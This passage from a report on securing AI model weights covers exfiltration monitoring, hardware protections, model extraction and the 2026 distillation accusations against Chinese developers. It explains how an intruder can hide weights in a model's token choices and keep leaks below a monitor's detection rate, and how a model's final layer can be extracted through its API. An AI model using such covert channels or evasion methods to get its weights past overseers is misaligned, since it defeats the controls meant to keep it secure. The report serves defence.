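| Daily output per account | Uncompressed | Chance of success | Compressed 32-fold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
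| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |

Adding one image a day speeds up the theft more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the language model's weights on different servers from those that assemble images and sound, so that only text has to leave the servers holding the weights.

The results also depend heavily on the daily chance of detection. If it were 1% instead of 0.1%, the compressed text-only theft would succeed about 15% of the time instead of 83%. The model assumes this chance stays the same however much data the thief sends, which probably overstates how often a fast theft would succeed. It also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which someone might notice.

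The study tested three changes to the weights themselves:

- *Making them harder to compress.* Extra training raised the cost of compression by 3% to 10%. A ten-day theft would take at most a day longer.
- *Changing them regularly.* The developer keeps rearranging the weights in ways that do not affect the model's answers, so pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this and got one layer working again quickly. Recovering a whole model proved much harder.
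- *Watermarking them.* The developer hides a short code in the weights that records where and when it made that copy. Adding the code to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. The researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

They consider the watermark the most promising of the three. It can show which server a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't slow a theft. Investigators would need the stolen file to read the watermark, so it would help most after police seized a computer or somebody leaked the copy.

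### Recomputing a sample of replies

A limit on outbound data cannot distinguish an ordinary reply from one that carries part of the model's weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to tell them apart.

The software uses random numbers to pick each token. An intruder who controls the server can instead choose tokens that encode data, for instance by writing "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The reply still reads normally, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can decode it. But the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked at each position.

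The check has four steps:

1. The provider logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of the logs and runs its own copy of the model on them. It can process a whole reply in one pass, which makes checking several times more efficient than writing.
3. It compares the tokens the server sent with those the seed should have produced.
4. Security staff investigate if there are too many suspicious differences.

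The random sample of replies to check can be small. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

Even an uncompromised server does not always reproduce its own replies exactly, which makes detection difficult. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which changes with the number of customers a server is handling. These tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. When Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times, the next token varied at about 5% of the points in the replies.

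The scheme therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly explain, so an intruder can still hide data by choosing between acceptable tokens. If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions, the intruder can send at most about 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 16 bits per token if they could choose freely from the whole vocabulary.

On an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the scheme cut the information an intruder could send out to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a provider that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

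That estimate is for uncompressed weights. If a thief could compress them 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues report for their small model, the theft would take less than two weeks instead of 200 days. The scheme would still be useful, because the same thief would need only an hour and a half without it.

### Too many false alarms

The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token reply would trigger at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, and about 99% of the time at a rate of 1%.

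A follow-up suggests that alarms on single tokens are unworkable. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model. When they set the 2025 scheme to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, the alarm went off in nearly every series of 250 honest replies. It also missed an intruder who did not know the seed but used only tokens that were likely under the model. This tested one simple way to use the scheme, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.

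Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine evidence across replies. They first calibrate a monitor by measuring how often honest replies contain mismatches, especially where the choice of token was not close. The monitor's score starts at 1. Once mismatches have become more common than expected, the monitor multiplies the score after each reply, by more than 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and by less than 1 if it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, the model and the software stay like those used for calibration.

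This method detected an intruder who lacked the seed in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An intruder who knew the seed was harder to detect, because they could hide data only where two tokens were nearly tied. The monitor detected such a leak after a median of 85 replies on one Qwen model, but on another it missed a slightly faster leak of 0.03 bits per token in every trial.

At that rate, if a provider sends out a terabyte of text a day, an intruder who tampered with every reply could remove about one gigabyte a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, or a little over three months with tenfold compression.

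A slow leak is still fast enough to steal an encryption key. A 256-bit key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, the length of 56 social media posts. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who first copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system. The attacker then needs only the key, so the size of the weights no longer protects them.

### What the checking scheme takes for granted

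The scheme works only if the intruder has not also taken over the server that checks the replies. The logs must be complete and hard to alter, and the intruder must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which replies the provider will check. The intruder must also have no other way to send data, such as varying the time between replies.

To meet these conditions, the developer must protect another copy of the weights, on the checking server. That server can be almost cut off from the outside because it only has to send out its results. The provider must also keep prompts and replies until it has checked them. If it has promised some customers not to store theirs, it must check that traffic immediately or leave it unchecked, and an intruder could hide data in unchecked traffic.

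### Protecting weights inside the hardware

Outbound limits and checks on replies work only if the intruder sends the weights through the provider's network. Someone with access to the machines could read the weights directly from memory, which is a particular concern for developers who rent computers in another company's data centre.

*Confidential computing* runs the model in a sealed-off part of the hardware. The processor encrypts the data in its memory and produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The developer can withhold the key to the weights until it has checked the attestation. This protects the weights from the cloud company's staff and from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. Attestation identifies the code but does not prove that it is secure, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may still get the weights out.

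*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added delay at about 10% to 20% and notes that most models run without this protection. Current systems leave the weights unencrypted in the AI chip's memory. They restrict which programs can read that memory, but someone who probes the hardware may be able to bypass the restriction. When several machines run a model together, one unprotected machine breaks the protection.

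A *secure weight module* would be a purpose-built device that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. It would have no operating system for an attacker to exploit, and would accept only a few kinds of request. Gekker and colleagues propose it as a defence against the most capable states, and suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. Nobody has built one, and the complete module is probably several years away. Estimates of the time needed to develop a case that could resist a state range from 18 months to four years. The module would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's outputs.

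*CloakLM* is software that scatters a model's weights around the AI chip's memory. Programs that run AI models normally store the weights in large blocks in a predictable order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can reassemble the model. Jain and colleagues did this for a model of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With CloakLM running, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. The software also fills the connection between the chip and the rest of the computer with meaningless traffic, which raised the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

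In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, CloakLM did not measurably slow replies, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. To test an attacker listening to the connection, Jain and colleagues had to simulate the listening device, and they tried to reconstruct only a small image classifier.

| Protection | Threat it addresses | Overhead | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Cloud staff, or an intruder elsewhere on the machine | About 10% to 20% more delay | Weights unencrypted in the AI chip's memory |
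| Secure weight module | Top state attackers, including those with physical access | Target of under 10% | Does not exist yet |
| CloakLM | Someone outside the serving software who reads raw memory or listens to the connection | Slower loading, no measurable delay to replies | No protection if the intruder controls the serving computer |

The gap in CloakLM is serious because an intruder who breaks in over the network may well control the serving computer. Jain and colleagues aim only to make reconstruction harder, and a better way of sorting the scattered pieces could make it easier again.

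### Choosing among the defences

A developer should start with an outbound limit, since it works against any theft over the network and does not require new hardware. The formula can help to set it. To make the theft of a one-terabyte model take at least 60 days, even with 16-fold compression, the developer would have to keep the unnoticed flow to about 1 gigabyte a day:

1,000 gigabytes/(16 × 60 days) ≈ 1 gigabyte a day.

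A small developer may be able to keep its spare capacity that low. A large provider probably cannot, and even if it could, an intruder might hide weights in the replies the provider has to let through. Large providers therefore have the most to gain from recomputing a sample of their replies.

A developer that rents its machines should use confidential computing where the chips support it. CloakLM could add some protection for the AI chip's memory, or serve as a stopgap on older hardware. If someone can build secure weight modules, they would make sense for models whose theft a leading state might make a top priority. Watermarks are cheap enough to add in any case.

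If influence operations were the only concern, the outbound limit alone might be enough.

Outbound limits and confidential computing are the furthest along of these defences. Anthropic had limits in place by May 2025, though it has not published the rate they allow. Cloud companies and chip makers sell confidential computing, and Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to hosted models. Recomputing replies is at an earlier stage. Rinberg and colleagues thank one adviser for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but do not name a provider that uses it. CloakLM and the watermark have been tested only by their inventors.

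## Copying a model through its own interface

Limits on outbound data do little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers, which leave the provider as ordinary customer traffic. A copier the provider has blocked may still collect answers through fraudulent, resold or hijacked accounts, so distillation can involve both account abuse and model theft.

The evidence concerns AI companies that allegedly copied their competitors' models. Most of the user accounts known to be involved were fraudulent rather than stolen, and no public case involves an influence operator.

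### Recovering the weights themselves

Exact extraction means working out a model's own parameters from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to small models on commercial services, including Amazon's. The simplest kind multiplies each of *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability *p*. If the service reports *p* precisely, each answer gives the copier one equation:

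log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>* + *b*.

There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen questions are enough. A service can round *p* or leave it out, which makes extraction harder but does not always prevent it.

Large language models have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody has published a similar shortcut for a whole model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only the last layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since *h* is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. With enough sets of scores, the researchers could work out *h* and then the layer itself, apart from how the internal numbers were arranged.

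The queries cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The researchers estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the interface features that had revealed the scores, which also hindered developers who used those features legitimately. Influence operators cannot generate social media posts with one layer, so the result matters to them only as a sign of what might become possible.

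### Training on the answers

In the original method of distillation, a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to the possible next tokens. At each position, training reduces

−Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*),

where *p*<sub>T</sub>(*v*) and *p*<sub>S</sub>(*v*) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *v*. A hosted model usually returns only the token it chose, *y*, so the copier has to settle for reducing −log *p*<sub>S</sub>(*y*). That is the same as training on any other text. Each token carries less information about the teacher, and the copier makes up for it by asking more questions and choosing them well.

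*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, describes four uses for a stronger model's output. The copier can have the stronger model write new training examples, explain its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student model's attempts at a problem. The last two use the stronger model more to correct or grade work than as an example to imitate.

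Anyone copying a model through its interface still needs a base model, computing power and skilled staff. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Toner leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

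### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through relays. One relay network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. During its campaign, MiniMax, one of the three developers, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

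Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to two US senators, described in ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

| Accused company | Date of Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
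| Alibaba | June 2026 | About 28.8 million, through some 25,000 accounts |

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Besides relays, the companies allegedly used cloud providers, services that route requests to many models, and premium subscriptions that whole teams shared.

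Relays can also collect training data. Tom's Hardware reports that relay operators keep every prompt and response, and that several Chinese developers described cheap access as mainly a way to attract customers whose logs could be sold. If a relay runs on a hijacked key, the key's owner is paying to produce a competitor's training data. Buyers of the logs may get responses from a worse model than they expected, because relays sometimes substitute one. One service sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored nearly 84%.

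### What the accused companies answered

Most of the accused companies have said little. TechInformed found no public response from the three accused in February. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions after the September advisory (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

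Moonshot had defended itself in July, when its open-weight model Kimi K3 came out. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied rumours that K3 was a distilled model and credited its performance to original design. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

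Xia's argument makes it very unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, since MiniMax allegedly needed only a day to switch to a new model. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who criticized K3 for other reasons, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

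### How much the copying helped

The claim that Chinese companies distil American models seems well supported. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, infrastructure and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. However, outsiders have not examined Anthropic's records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on AI chips.

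The size of the benefit is much less certain. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, but Toner doubts it is even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Measuring the effect directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS, which favours sanctions against the copiers, estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that analysts lack the necessary data.

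CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and compares a third of that with the 6.4 billion tokens in one of the training sets for DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, its share would be about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 training set. The comparison is more apt for MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges.

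Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of V3 might explain some of the entries, but both models came out after the stated period. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can run without an account. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

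### Is distillation theft?

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google made its Gemini Flash models this way. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and companies largely accept this if the result does not compete with their products. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral and common technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it accuses the United States of double standards.

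This is a good defence of the technique but not of the way the companies allegedly got access. Chinese open-weight models are public, so an American company that distils one does not need a false identity. Anthropic complains of false accounts, evasion of its regional block and breach of its terms. If the allegations are true, "breach of contract" and perhaps "fraud" describe the conduct more precisely than "theft", because Anthropic still has its model and nobody took its weights.

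Trade secret law might give developers more protection. Toner suggests that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, but treats this as an open question. American developers also have a weak moral claim to exclusive use of their models' output, since they trained those models partly on text scraped from other people's websites.

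### Defences and their cost to honest customers

A provider can look for accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed the same patterns and coordinated their timing. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for expert data analysis from hundreds of accounts look suspicious, even if each request looks innocent by itself. However, students in one course may also share a network and a template prompt, and Toner expects many defences to wrongly flag legitimate use.

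Linking accounts across companies also raises a privacy problem. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their prompts and outputs with the developers whose models it hosts, so a copier can spread requests over several clouds and show each company only part of the campaign. CNAS proposes that companies exchange fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the text. Honest customers would still have to trust that their prompts do not end up in the shared database by mistake.

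Rate limits do surprisingly little. Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so the average account made about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy office worker might:

28.8 million/(25,000 × 45) ≈ 26.

If Anthropic had limited every account to 20 a day, the copier would have needed about 32,000 accounts instead of 25,000, and the limit would have interrupted many paying customers. Limits on new accounts would be less disruptive, and the agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

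Many developers hide their models' reasoning because step-by-step solutions make valuable training data, but this also makes it harder for honest users to check an answer or see where it went wrong. Copiers can still ask a model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, also reports that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could have made distillation cheaper.

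The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This may be the most troubling defence, because a customer mistaken for a copier may keep paying for and relying on slightly worse answers without knowing it, whereas a customer who was wrongly banned would know and could appeal. Anthropic is developing such countermeasures and intends them not to affect legitimate customers, but any such system depends on identifying copiers correctly.

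A watermark can help a provider detect copying after it has happened. The provider slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret key, and a model trained on enough of the text learns the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) could detect this preference in an open-weight model with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. But a watermark cannot show how the text reached the developer. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin already circulate online, so a developer's model could test positive even if the developer never opened a false account. Another drawback is that the provider has to alter the wording of everything customers ask for, which leaves a hidden mark in their text.

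Legal terms give a provider grounds to close accounts or sue, but they have little force against a company in another country. They can also discourage researchers who are unsure whether their project counts as competition. Regional blocks shut out ordinary people along with the copiers. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a user in China calls relays a "lifeline" after Anthropic cracked down on VPNs, despite knowing the risks to their data. Customers like this give relays more revenue and more innocent traffic to hide the copying in.

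### From copied models to influence operations

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that authoritarian governments could use them for disinformation campaigns. In April, Kratsios said that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers neutral and truthful, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Any effect on influence operations would be indirect and depend on several steps.

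| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Distillation makes a company's model more capable | Good, but the size of the gain is unknown |
| The model has weaker safeguards than the original | Plausible; Anthropic gives no test results |
| The company releases the weights | Strong for several models, including Kimi K3 |
| An influence operator uses the model | Thin; one relevant military project |
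| The operator gains something that other open-weight models lack | None |

The second step is plausible because a student model trained mostly on solutions to coding problems has few refusals in its training data. The student's developer can add safeguards, but they may serve other purposes. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid such subjects. This is evidence of censorship in a product but not of an influence operation.

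The military project is the closest thing to a direct link. CNAS reports that Unit 61716 of China's People's Liberation Army, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on an AI system powered by DeepSeek. This connects an accused company's model to an organisation that runs influence operations, but it does not show what the system produced, or that the unit needed any ability DeepSeek had taken from an American model.

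The last step is the least plausible for ordinary propaganda. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mainly targeted coding, tool use and complex reasoning, and writing comments requires little of these. The open-weight Llama 3 was enough for CopyCop. Better tool use could matter more for agents that run large numbers of fake personas, but no documented influence operation depends on a distilled model for that.

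An operator could also distil on a small scale, using 10,000 sample posts to fine-tune an open-weight model to write in a particular style. At the earlier price, the samples would cost $22.50. There is no public case of this. It would probably escape every defence designed for campaigns of millions of exchanges, so the provider's best chance of catching it would be to recognise the deceptive content of the samples before the operator left.
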